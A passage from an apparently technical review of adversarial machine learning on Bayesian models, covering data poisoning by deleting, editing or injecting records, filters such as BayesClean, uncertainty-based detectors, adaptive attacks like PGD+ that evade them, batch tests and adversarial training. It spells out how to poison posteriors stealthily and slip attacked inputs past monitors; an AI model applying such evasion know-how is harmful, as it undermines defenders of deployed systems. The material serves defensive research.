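*Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) lets the attacker change the numbers inside the records. As Naveiro and colleagues describe it, the paper still uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a full target posterior, and it covers models whose prior and likelihood give a posterior of a known form. In these models, the posterior depends on the data only through a few totals, which for the 20 measurements are their sum and count.

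To lower the posterior mean from 1.0 to 0.8, the attacker has to reduce the sum of the measurements by 4. They could change the measurement of 3.0 to −1.0, or lower every measurement by 0.2. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of the noise standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice in any single record. The number of records stays at 20, so the posterior variance doesn't change and counting the records wouldn't detect the attack.

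Editing is also less limited than deletion, because an attacker who can only delete has to work with the records that exist. Changing the 3.0 to −17 would alone move the posterior mean to zero, though such a value would stand out.

### Why the attacker must keep resampling

An evasion attacker can reuse one stored set of posterior draws at every step. In a poisoning attack, every change to the weights produces a different posterior, so the old draws come from the wrong distribution. Unless the posterior has a known form, the attacker has to rerun the sampler at each step.

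Reweighting the old draws helps only while the old and new posteriors overlap. If a normal posterior moves by two standard deviations without changing shape, 1,000 reweighted draws are only about as informative as 20 fresh ones. A better shortcut, which both groups of researchers use, is to start each run of the sampler where the last one ended, since the posterior changes gradually.

Attacks on small models take a modest amount of computing time. On a large server, an attack on the house-price model took 11 to 156 seconds with the searches that resample and about 6 seconds with FGSM, which needs only one gradient. The attack on the microcredit trial took less than three minutes. For a Bayesian neural network (BNN), each step could require another long sampling run. Carreau and colleagues suggest using variational inference to attack larger models.

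Poisoning is mathematically simpler in one respect. The evasion attack on a full predictive distribution needs a multilevel correction because its gradient is a ratio of averages. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the poisoning gradient is a difference of averages, so even a few draws give an unbiased estimate. With the maximum mean discrepancy, the gradient is a product of averages, so Naveiro and colleagues split their draws into two sets, as Arce and colleagues do in the point attack. These estimates, like those for the evasion attacks, assume independent draws from the exact posterior.

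### Confident errors on clean inputs

A poisoned model can give confident wrong answers to ordinary queries. False or incomplete records can constrain the parameters as tightly as accurate ones, but around the wrong values. An ordinary query resembles the training inputs, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is low, and a system that refuses uncertain inputs will answer it.

The microcredit attack shows that poisoning can increase confidence. The estimated effect changed sign, and its standard deviation fell from 6.02 to 3.22. The number of records had hardly changed, so the estimated noise level must have fallen by nearly half. The 20 altered records had accounted for most of the apparent variance in profits, so the data looked more consistent without their influence.

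Injected records can instead widen the predictive distribution if the model estimates its noise level from the data, because false records that conflict with genuine ones make the data look noisier. A defender may notice the widening, but a deletion attack that removes conflicting records leaves no such sign.

### Filtering suspicious records

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) propose BayesClean, a defence that filters the training records before the final fit. It fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the data, including any poison, and compares each recorded outcome with the predictive distribution at that input. It accepts records within c₁ standard deviations of the predictive mean, rejects those more than c₂ away, and flags those in between for inspection. In their experiments, the researchers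 discarded the flagged records instead of inspecting them.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite match this description. It compares the absolute value of the outcome with the absolute value of the mean plus c₁ standard deviations. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and c₁ = 2, the filter would accept an outcome of 0, which is ten standard deviations too low. The filter should presumably use an interval on both sides of the mean.

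Many earlier filters require the user to know what share of the data is poisoned, and another, DUTI, requires a small set of trusted records. BayesClean requires neither. Its designers tested it against an attack that injects records chosen to balance damage against the risk of detection. That risk is lowest when the injected records fall about one typical error above or below the regression line for the clean data, where many clean records also fall.

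On four datasets, including loans and house prices, the earlier filters mostly worked when the share of poisoned records was low and failed when it was high. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the filters made predictions worse than no defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that this happens because enough false records pull the regression line towards them. The honest records then have the larger errors, so a filter that discards records with large errors discards honest ones. In a simulated example, a filter called TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number.

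BayesClean did better than most alternatives when more than about 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned. Poisoned records raise the estimated noise level and widen the interval, so the filter rejects fewer clean records. But a wider interval also lets the attacker use false records that are further off without having them rejected. The attacker in these tests did not know about BayesClean, and one who did could place false records just inside the interval.

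The filter also works only if poisoned records look wrong, so it can't detect deletions, and it may keep copies of real records while rejecting genuine measurements. After the attacker adds 20 copies of 3.0 to the 20 measurements, the predictive mean is 2.0. With the noise variance still fixed at 1, a limit of two standard deviations accepts every copy and rejects genuine measurements below about 0.

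Removing duplicates would stop that attack, but as Carreau and colleagues point out, real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and deletion attacks would still work. The attacks on the soil and radon data used only deletions.

### Posteriors that tolerate contamination

A statistician can also keep every record and limit its influence by using a Student-t likelihood, which allows for occasional extreme values, instead of a normal one. Under a normal likelihood, each measurement pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance r. Under a Student-t likelihood with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the pull is 5r/(4 + r²), which peaks at 1.25 when r is 2 and then declines. If someone changes a measurement to −17, it is 18 from the honest mean and its pull is only 0.27, compared with 1 for a measurement 1 unit away.

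This limits the damage from extreme edits. A heavy-tailed likelihood would probably also have weakened the microcredit attack, since the extreme profits would have had little influence even before the attack, but Carreau and colleagues did not test one. It would help much less against the 20 copies of 3.0, because each is 2 units from the honest mean, where the pull is strongest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested Huber regression, a non-Bayesian method that also caps the influence of large errors, and it did poorly on three of their four datasets. Methods of this kind assume that contamination is rare or extreme, but a careful attacker can add many poisoned points with moderate values.

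Another option is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each record counts as a fraction of a record. With a power of one half, the posterior after the 20 copies has a standard deviation of 0.224 instead of 0.158. This reduces false confidence but does not correct the error, because the mean is still 2.0, about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest estimate.

A strong prior does resist the shift, because it acts like extra records that the attacker cannot touch. If the prior in the example carried as much information as 20 measurements averaging 1.0, deleting the largest measurement would lower the mean by 0.051 instead of 0.105. Carreau and colleagues tested this on the house-price data with 30 changes. In each row, the attacker knows the defender's prior:

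| Prior on the coefficient for rooms | Posterior mean, clean data | Posterior mean, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe, which favours values near zero | 3.21 | 0.74 |
| Very wide | 3.15 | 0.61 |
| Mean 3.0, variance 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.67 |
| Mean 3.0, variance 0.01 | 3.10 | 1.38 |

Only the narrowest prior made much difference, and its mean was already close to the clean estimate. A defender with such good information from other sources needs the data less. If the prior had been wrong, it would have reduced the influence of clean records just as much.

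Keeping the prior secret did not help, because attacks computed with one prior worked about as well against models with another. Presumably the data outweighed all but the narrowest prior. Naveiro and colleagues note that existing Bayesian defences with an explicit model of the attacker deal with evasion, and they suggest extending those defences to poisoning.

### Auditing how much depends on a few records

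A statistician can also use deletion attacks to test a result before acting on it, by estimating how few deletions would reverse it and comparing that number with how many records an outsider could plausibly remove. Naveiro and colleagues describe two such audits, one by Broderick, Giordano and Meager and an extension by Nguyen and others to posteriors computed by sampling. Both rank the records once by their estimated influence on the conclusion and treat the highest-ranked ones as candidates for removal.

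The ranking is quick to compute, but it can make a result look safer than it is. When the attacker may only delete records and targets a single posterior average, FGSM produces essentially the same ranking as these audits. On the soil data, FGSM failed to bring the flooding coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions, while a search that updated its gradients came close with 20. Deleting records changes the influence of those that remain, so an audit should recompute influence after each group of deletions.

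An audit of this kind assumes that the attacker deletes records, so a result that survives many deletions could still be vulnerable to edits or injections. It doesn't need to assume how stealthy the attacker is or what share of the data is false. It works best before an attack, because it can remove more records but can't restore those already missing.

It may still give a warning if the attacker has moved the result only just past the threshold. The poisoned microcredit interval began at 0.02, so a few more changes would probably have made it include zero again. An attacker with a larger budget could avoid the warning by moving the result well past the threshold.

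## Detecting attacked inputs by their uncertainty

A defender who trusts the training data still has to deal with altered queries. One option is to leave the model as it is and refuse any query that looks attacked. The detector computes an uncertainty score u(x), either predictive entropy or mutual information, and applies one rule:

reject x if u(x) > τ, otherwise return the prediction

This is selective prediction used as a defense against an attacker. The defender can set the uncertainty threshold τ on clean data, for example at the level that only 5% of clean inputs exceed. The defense relies on attacked inputs lying away from the training data, where nothing constrains the posterior draws to agree.

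Even a detector that works will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it rejects 80% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, and attackers alter one input in a thousand. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 8 attacked ones and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it rejects were attacked.

### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

The premise describes a typical altered input, but an attacker doesn't submit a typical one. For the detector to stop every attack, the least uncertain wrong answer within the budget must still be above the threshold:

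min u(x′) > τ, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and a wrong predicted label

Detection by uncertainty assumes that wrong answers have high uncertainty. If one wrong answer in a million has low uncertainty, random noise will almost never produce it, but a search that follows the gradient of the uncertainty can find it. An attack that looks for confident wrong answers therefore selects the inputs for which the assumption is false.

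The detector does force the attacker to make a larger change to the input. In the logistic regression used earlier, moving from (0, 2) to the decision boundary takes a change of length 1.79, but the entropy at the boundary is 1 bit. If the detector rejects everything above 0.5 bits, the attacker has to continue until the wrong class has a probability of 89%, which takes a change of length 2.72. This raises the necessary budget by about half, which stops an attacker with a budget of 2 but not one with a budget of 3.

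### Early detectors and the attacks on them

Feng and colleagues survey the early history. In 2017, Feinman and others proposed a first scheme based on the uncertainty of dropout networks, and reported that it detected adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year, along with most other detection schemes of the time. Also in 2017, Rawat and others reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, but they tested them only against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on MNIST digits.

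In 2018, Grosse and others attacked both the labels and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. Feng and colleagues call this the first demonstration that Bayesian detection is vulnerable, which is true only if Feinman's dropout detector doesn't count as Bayesian. A Gaussian process is the infinite-width limit of a Bayesian neural network (BNN), and its posterior can be computed exactly for small regression problems. But classification needs an approximation, so this attack doesn't show whether an exact posterior would have resisted it.

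### Cats, dogs and noise

The most encouraging evidence came from Smith and Gal in the same year. They used Monte Carlo dropout with ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs, and attacked the test images with ten gradient steps and a budget of 10/255. As a control, they made noisy copies with changes of the same size, because a useful detector should react to the attack and not to just any disturbance. They reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular could help detect the attacked images.

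Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three errors:

- The normalisation layers were in training mode, in which a network rescales each image using the average and spread of the current batch. The code processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which group an image came from.
- The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This left almost nothing of the picture, and the noisy images became nearly identical, with very low epistemic uncertainty.
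- The attack applied softmax twice, the same error that weakened the published attacks on accuracy.

The clipping alone can make a useless detector look good. Suppose the detector can't tell clean images from attacked ones, so it ranks an attacked image above a clean one half the time. If it always ranks attacked images above the ruined noisy ones, and the harmless group is half clean and half noisy, it will be right in 75% of comparisons.

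After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system rejected more of the uncertain images. Detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues plotted a different measure from the one Smith and Gal had used, so the results don't show how far the original scores would fall. The corrections also don't affect Smith and Gal's results on blended digits. Mutual information did rise for those images, but nobody had searched for blends on which it stayed low.

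The original attack, run correctly, was enough to defeat the detector. Running it for forty steps did more damage, though the gradients had begun to shrink. Feng and colleagues avoided the shrinking gradients by first attacking the network with dropout switched off, then using the result as the starting point for an attack on the full model's uncertainty. This reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

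### PGD+

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. Against an uncertainty threshold, the attacker needs a wrong label and low entropy together. Feng and colleagues do this in two stages, in an attack they call PGD+:

1. Take 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) that lower the probability of the label the model gave to the clean image.
2. From there, take 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy, staying within the budget around the original image.

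The attack uses the model's predicted label, so it doesn't need the true one. In tests, it was stronger than both an 80-step attack aimed at the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

They tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and scored the detectors by average selective accuracy, the same measure as in their clothing experiment. A random detector scores about 50% if the attack makes every label wrong. The budgets were the same as in their tests of accuracy, and the noise column replaces the attacked images with noisy ones:

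| Images | Inference method | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | 99.9% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 100.0% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Variational inference on weights | 100.0% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Variational inference on functions | 98.8% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 98.8% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
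| FashionMNIST | The three approximate methods | 98–99% | 62–75% | 31–32% | 24–29% |
| CIFAR-10 | The three approximate methods | 99% | 77–85% | 20–23% | 20% |

The approximate methods were much worse than random guessing at detecting attacked images. Their networks were more certain about most of the attacked images than about the clean ones, so a threshold on uncertainty would have tended to reject the clean images and accept the attacked ones.

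HMC was an exception on MNIST, where it scored 60.2%, well above random, although Feng and colleagues write that all the methods failed and came close to the minimum possible score. PGD left the HMC network right on fewer than 1% of the digits, so the score reflects uncertainty that separated some of the attacked digits from the clean ones, not labels that survived the attack. On FashionMNIST, the score fell to 41.3%, below random, with an attack budget a third as large.

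The MNIST result may also make HMC look better than it is, because the attack again used only ten posterior draws per step. Dropout on MNIST was the only clear case in which plain PGD did more damage than PGD+, but the 2.7-point gap isn't much larger than the variation between runs.

### Why attacking the label was often enough

PGD has no term for uncertainty, yet it fooled most of these detectors. The reason is that its loss keeps rising after the label has changed. With two classes:

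| Probability of the true class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.14 bits |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 bit |
| 11% | 2.21 | 0.50 bits |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.01 bits |

Predictive entropy rises as an attack moves an input toward the decision boundary and falls once the input has crossed it. An attack that stops soon after the label changes leaves the input near the boundary, where an entropy-based detector is most likely to flag it. PGD continues until it runs out of steps or budget, by which point the model is more confident in its prediction than it was on the clean image.

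Following the gradient tends to concentrate the lost probability on the wrong class that is already most likely. With ten classes, spreading it over the nine wrong ones could leave an entropy of up to 3.17 bits. The derivative of the loss −log p_y with respect to the score of a wrong class k is p_k, the probability that class already has. If the true class has 50%, one wrong class 40% and another 10%, the attack pushes up the first wrong class four times as hard as the second, and its lead grows.

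For a Bayesian model, the loss contains the average probability over posterior draws. Its derivative with respect to the score of class k in draw m is proportional to p_my·p_mk, the product of the probabilities that draw m gives to the true class y and to class k. Each draw therefore tends to settle on its own leading wrong class, and nothing in the loss makes different draws settle on the same one. If half the draws put all their probability on one wrong digit and half on another, the true class has a probability of zero, but the entropy of the averaged prediction is still 1 bit. Draws from HMC are more diverse than those from the approximate methods, which may be why the HMC detector kept some information under plain PGD.

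The size of the errors fits this account. Feng and colleagues also report the average negative log probability of the true class among the images the system kept. Under PGD on MNIST, it was 10.4 for dropout (equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 33,000) and 4.1 for HMC (about 1 in 58).

### Landmines and CLIP

Detectors of this type continue to appear. Lekhak was the lead author of one proposal, for classifying landmines and other munitions from photographs. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 5,208 images from a simulated dataset and ran each test image through it 100 times with dropout switched on. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the outputs. For one image of a grenade, they report:

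| Input | Budget | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.222 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 5.614 |

Every attack changed the label and raised the variance, and PGD raised it far more than FGSM. This seems to contradict the results on digits, where PGD lowered the uncertainty.

The two experiments probably measured different things. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. Variances of 2.454 and 5.614 must come from the network's raw scores. The only dropout layer sits just before the final layer, so if an attack doubles the features that reach it, the scores roughly double and their variance quadruples. Doubling the scores also makes the class probabilities more extreme. The high variance under PGD may therefore indicate a very confident wrong answer, which an entropy threshold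 would have let through.

That could make the variance of the scores a useful signal against an attacker who ignores it. Lekhak and colleagues did not test an attacker who also keeps the variance low, set a threshold, or report a detection rate. A threshold would be hard to choose, because one noisy training image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, higher than the grenade had under any of the FGSM attacks. They present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it may not work against every attack.

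In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (December 2025), by contrast, attacks on CLIP lowered entropy on most datasets, even though they were not adaptive, meaning they were not designed with a detector in mind. On those datasets, an entropy threshold would tend to reject clean images before attacked ones.

As a remedy, the same paper fine-tunes CLIP so that its outputs for attacked images resemble those for clean ones in both the ranking of the classes and the total strength of the evidence. This made the order of clean and attacked uncertainties more consistent. The paper describes two further attacks as adaptive but reports only the model's accuracy under them. An attacker who targeted the new uncertainty score directly might be able to lower it again.

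### Testing a batch of queries

A detector can also test inputs as a group instead of one at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images and tests whether the two come from the same distribution. Grouping images by origin was an error in the cats and dogs experiment because that detector was supposed to work on individual images, but *USAD* is meant to test groups.

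The test passes every image through the classifier and takes its features from the layer before the output. It then computes two statistics:

- The variance discrepancy compares how widely the features are spread. A similarity function gives 1 for identical features and nearly 0 for distant ones, and the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the queries 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the discrepancy is their squared difference, 0.09.
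- The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how the features react to noise. The test adds random noise to each image several times, computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, and compares the distribution of these matrices in the two sets.

USAD combines the two statistics, with weights that account for their correlation on clean data. It then pools the batch with the reference set, reshuffles them at random many times and recomputes the combined statistic each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, USAD flags the batch. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for a batch that comes from the same distribution as the reference set.

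Neither statistic requires a posterior, so "uncertainty" here refers to spread and instability. The test also doesn't require an attack to raise uncertainty. The squared difference is as large for features that cluster too tightly as for features that spread too widely, so the test could also detect a batch of suspiciously uniform inputs.

Zhou and colleagues did test an adaptive attack, in which PGD pushes towards a wrong label while keeping the test statistic small. The table gives the share of fully attacked batches that the test flagged, for CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of 4/255:

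| Test | Plain PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive, 10 queries | Adaptive, 20 queries | Adaptive, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Reaction to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Spread detected attacks better than the reaction to noise did, until the attacker knew that spread was being measured. The reaction to noise was harder to suppress, and an attacker who had to suppress both at once mostly failed. For comparison, the best earlier test in the study, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, flagged 75.2% of batches of ten inputs under plain PGD.

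This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for an entropy threshold, but it only covers attackers who send nothing but attacked inputs. When Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into batches of 50, the share of plain PGD batches that USAD flagged fell to 90% with 60% clean images and to 35% with 80% (40 clean and ten attacked). The same ten attacked images always set off the alarm when sent alone. Spread alone did better than the combined test on the batches with 80% clean images, flagging 77.8%. An attacker who both adapts and sends mostly ordinary queries would presumably be even harder to catch.

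The winery needs only one altered wine to get through. A batch test can't identify that wine even if it raises an alarm, so the agency would have to inspect the whole batch. The test also raises false alarms. A system that handles 10,000 clean queries in batches of 50 runs 200 tests, and on average up to ten of them will flag a clean batch. A harmless change in the queries, such as a new camera, can cause more false alarms, because the test detects differences from the reference set whether or not they come from an attack.

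### What a reliable detector would imply

Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tramèr showing that a robust detector of attacked inputs can be turned into a robust classifier, though by a computationally inefficient method. Detecting an attacked input is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

The inefficiency rules out building a practical classifier this way, so the result is more useful for judging claims about detectors. Feng and colleagues argue that a reported high-confidence detector deserves as much scrutiny as a reported robust classifier. Many proposed robust classifiers have failed under better attacks, and by their account only those trained on attacked examples have held up at the usual attack budgets. If a simple threshold on entropy appears to do far better than these classifiers, the more likely explanation is that it was tested against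 a weak attack.

### Attacks that a threshold can catch

FGSM takes a single step without correcting it, so it often ends near a decision boundary or in a region where the draws disagree. It also leaves some labels correct, so random rejection would score between 51% and 71% on the four MNIST networks. Rejection by uncertainty scored between 75% and 89%. Uncertainty therefore helps detect one-step attacks, and probably any attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

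It is less clear how well uncertainty detects transferred attacks, which the attacker computes on a substitute model. The substitute and the real model may assign an altered input to the same wrong class but with different confidence. Arce and colleagues found that control over the predictive variance transferred badly in their synthetic regression, but Galil and El-Yaniv distorted the confidence of large image networks using only substitutes. Feng and colleagues leave open how well BNNs withstand transferred attacks and how detection depends on the attack budget. With a small budget, an attacker may be able to cause a wrong label but not a confident one, as in the logistic regression with a budget of 2.

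An uncertainty threshold can filter out crude attacks with little effort, provided the defender can do something useful with the rejected inputs. But it also exposes the system to underconfidence attacks, which raise the model's uncertainty on ordinary queries so that the system rejects them.

### Why the detector misses poisoning

A detector of this kind measures how well a query fits what the model has learned, and an ordinary query still fits after an attacker poisons the training data. The score u(x) comes from the poisoned posterior π(γ|D′), and so does the threshold if the defender sets it after training.

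In the linear regression with known noise, false outcomes change the predictive mean but not the predictive variance, so no choice of τ can separate a poisoned prediction from a clean one.

A backdoor can make a detector accept inputs it would previously have rejected. Before the attack in the earlier regression example, a threshold of 0.5 on the epistemic variance would have rejected a query with the trigger. The nine poisoned records lower the variance at that query enough for the same threshold to accept it.

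The batch test also can't detect poisoning from ordinary queries. It passes the reference images and the queries through the same poisoned network, so if both sets are clean, they still have the same distribution and the test flags them no more often than before. Poisoning that widens the posterior may noticeably increase the number of rejected queries if the defender keeps the old threshold. Otherwise, the defender needs to compare the predictions with outcomes from a trusted source.

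## Adversarial training, recovery of the clean input, and certified bounds

Other defences are meant to answer an altered query correctly instead of refusing it. A defender can train the model on altered inputs, or estimate the clean input from the altered one. For some models, a defender can also prove that no change within a given budget affects the answer.

### Adversarial training with a posterior

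Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each training example to find a nearby input with a high loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss there:

minimise over γ: Σᵢ max L(x′, yᵢ; γ), with the maximum over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

This produces a single setting of γ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, fitted a normal distribution q to each weight instead, and maximised

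Σᵢ min E_q[log π(yᵢ|x′,γ)] − KL(q‖prior)

with the minimum over the same ball. Apart from the minimum, this is the usual objective of variational inference. They also multiplied the KL term by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the prior. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with budgets in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
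| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian neural network (BNN) without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, and Feng and colleagues later confirmed this with stronger attacks. The two kinds of network shared most of their weaknesses. Attacks computed on one did about 85% as much damage to the other as attacks computed on the target itself.

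The advantage over adversarial training is less certain. At each step, the attack drew one new set of weights and followed the gradient of the loss for those weights. It therefore maximised the average loss of the draws rather than the loss of the averaged prediction, an error that Feng and colleagues found in other work. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps and saw little change, but extra steps don't correct the objective. The adversarially trained network has only one set of weights, so the attack on it didn't have this problem.

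### Earlier models of the attacker

Ye and Zhu proposed a different combination, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, in 2018. It alternates between drawing parameters that fit an altered dataset and drawing an altered dataset that the parameters fit badly. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both of these steps as its conditional distributions, because the first step requires the joint density to fall as the loss rises and the second requires it to rise. The sampler therefore has no valid posterior to converge to, although the method might still work in practice.

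Gallego and others avoided this problem in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (2024). Their defender treats the attacker as a decision maker whose aims are not known for certain, simulates what various plausible attackers would do, and infers which clean inputs could have led to the observed input.

Suppose a rating agency believes that 90% of wineries report an indicator honestly and 10% raise it by 0.2. It receives a value of 0.5. If true values of 0.3 are nine times as common as true values of 0.5, the winery's true value is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. The agency should then average its predictions for the two values.

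Gallego and others used approximate Bayesian computation to find such probabilities by simulation. The method generates many clean inputs, attacks each one, and keeps those whose altered versions are close to the observation. It works badly when inputs have many features. If a simulated wine has a one in ten chance of matching each of 11 indicators, and the matches are independent, only one in a hundred billion will match them all. Arce and colleagues also point out that the framework covers only classification.

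### Inferring the clean input

In October 2025, Arce and colleagues published a unified framework that applies the same idea to regression and classification. It describes the attacker by a channel π(x′|x,γ), the probability that a clean input x becomes x′ (they write θ for γ). The channel can depend on γ because the attacker may know the model. It can be Gaussian noise, a gradient attack with noise added to its result, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network that learns to attack.

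In the reactive defence, the defender trains the model normally and treats the clean input as unknown at prediction time. If φ stands for the parameters of the distribution of clean inputs, the prediction is a nested expectation:

π(y|x′,D) = E_{γ,φ|D}[ E_{x|x′,γ,φ}[ π(y|x,γ) ] ]

The inner expectation averages the predictions of one posterior draw over the clean inputs that could have produced x′. Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

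π(x|x′,γ,φ) ∝ π(x′|x,γ) π(x|φ)

The outer expectation then averages over the posterior. This formula assumes that a single query contains negligible information about γ and φ.

The computation is difficult because it requires a model of clean inputs, π(x|φ), which for images is harder to build than a classifier. It also requires the channel density, which has no formula for most multi-step attacks. The inner expectation depends on x′, so the defender has to recompute it for every query and every posterior draw.

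Arce and colleagues replace the model of clean inputs with a random sample of training inputs. Their default uses 100 training inputs and 5 posterior draws, so each query requires 500 evaluations of the channel. If the channel is a one-step attack plus Gaussian noise, each evaluation requires attacking a training input and measuring how far the result is from x′. This increased the time per prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds on MNIST digits, but only about fivefold on regression data with 8 to 11 features.

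A second version drops the assumption about γ. It gives more weight to posterior draws under which x′ is a likely result of an attack:

weight of draw s ∝ Σᵢ π(x′|xᵢ,γ_s)

If the channel is the same for every γ, as with plain Gaussian noise, these weights are all equal and the two versions agree. Otherwise, the altered query changes the weights of the posterior draws, which until now only poisoning could do. The effect lasts for one query, but an attacker who knows the defence could try to choose an x′ that gives more weight to the draws that most help the attack.

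### Training through the channel

The proactive defence does most of the work before any query arrives. It replaces the likelihood of each training label with its average over the channel:

π(yᵢ|xᵢ,γ) becomes E[π(yᵢ|x′,γ)], with x′ drawn from π(x′|xᵢ,γ)

The paper's equation for a single label prints x instead of x′ inside this average, which would leave the likelihood unchanged, but its formula for the posterior is right:

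π(γ|D) ∝ π(γ) ∏ᵢ E[π(yᵢ|x′,γ)]

The defender doesn't need a model of clean inputs. The system averages over the new posterior as usual, so predictions take no longer than before.

Variational inference requires the logarithm of each average, which is difficult to estimate without bias. Arce and colleagues therefore maximise the average of the logarithms, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average. This also changes how much each altered input affects training. Suppose that the channel produces two altered inputs with equal probability, and the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The gradient of the exact objective gives the first input nine times the weight of the second, even though the model already handles the first well. The approximation weights both equally, and adversarial training would consider only the second. The approximation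 may be better than the exact posterior for a defender who fears the worst case.

### Where the labels come from

The reactive defence assumes that the label depends on the clean input, while the proactive defence assumes that it depends on the altered input. Wine quality, for example, fits the reactive assumption because it depends on what is in the bottle, which a false declaration does not change.

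Arce and colleagues use a linear model with one covariate to prove that the defences generally give different predictions. We can put numbers into that model. Let x be standard normal and let y be 2x plus noise with a variance of 1. The attacker multiplies x by 1.5 and adds noise with a variance of 0.25. With unlimited training data, the predictions are:

| Query | No defence | Reactive | Proactive |
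|---|---|---|---|
| 3, altered | 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2, unaltered | 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

For the altered query, 3.6 is the best possible prediction, because the clean inputs that lead to an observed value of 3 average 1.8. The proactive prediction is slightly wrong even though the attacker behaves exactly as the defence assumes. For the unaltered query, the right answer is 4, and both defences predict far too low a value because they assume that every query has passed through the attack. A defender who expects mostly unaltered queries should include them in the channel.

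The proactive assumption is reasonable for images, since a slightly altered picture of a seven still shows a seven. It is harder to defend for measurements, because one wine's altered indicators may be another's true indicators. A model that has to predict the same quality for both wines must respond less to the indicators.

### Two older defences as special cases

Adversarial training is a limiting case of the proactive defence. If the channel always returns the highest-loss input in the ball, each averaged likelihood becomes the likelihood at that input. If the defender also has a flat prior and keeps only the most probable γ, the problem becomes the minimisation at the start of the discussion of adversarial training.

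Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and others developed in 2019, is a special case of the reactive defence. It assumes that the defender uses single best values for γ and φ, that all clean inputs are equally plausible, and that the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The clean input is then normally distributed around x′, so the defence adds noise to the query many times and combines the predictions. Cohen's version takes a vote among the predicted labels, while the Bayesian formula averages the probabilities.

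Smoothing is valuable mainly because it provides a guarantee. With two classes, if the winning class receives a share p of the votes, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can reverse the result, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, this bound is 0.64. In practice, the defender estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

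This guarantee holds even if the attack doesn't resemble Gaussian noise. The general reactive defence has no such guarantee, because its prediction depends on the posterior, the training inputs and the assumed attack.

### Results on digits

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST, using a small convolutional BNN fitted by variational inference. All the attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 2. The entropy attack tries to make the prediction as uncertain as possible. The last three columns give the average negative log probability of the true digit, for which lower is better:

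| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, entropy attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD | Log loss, entropy attack |
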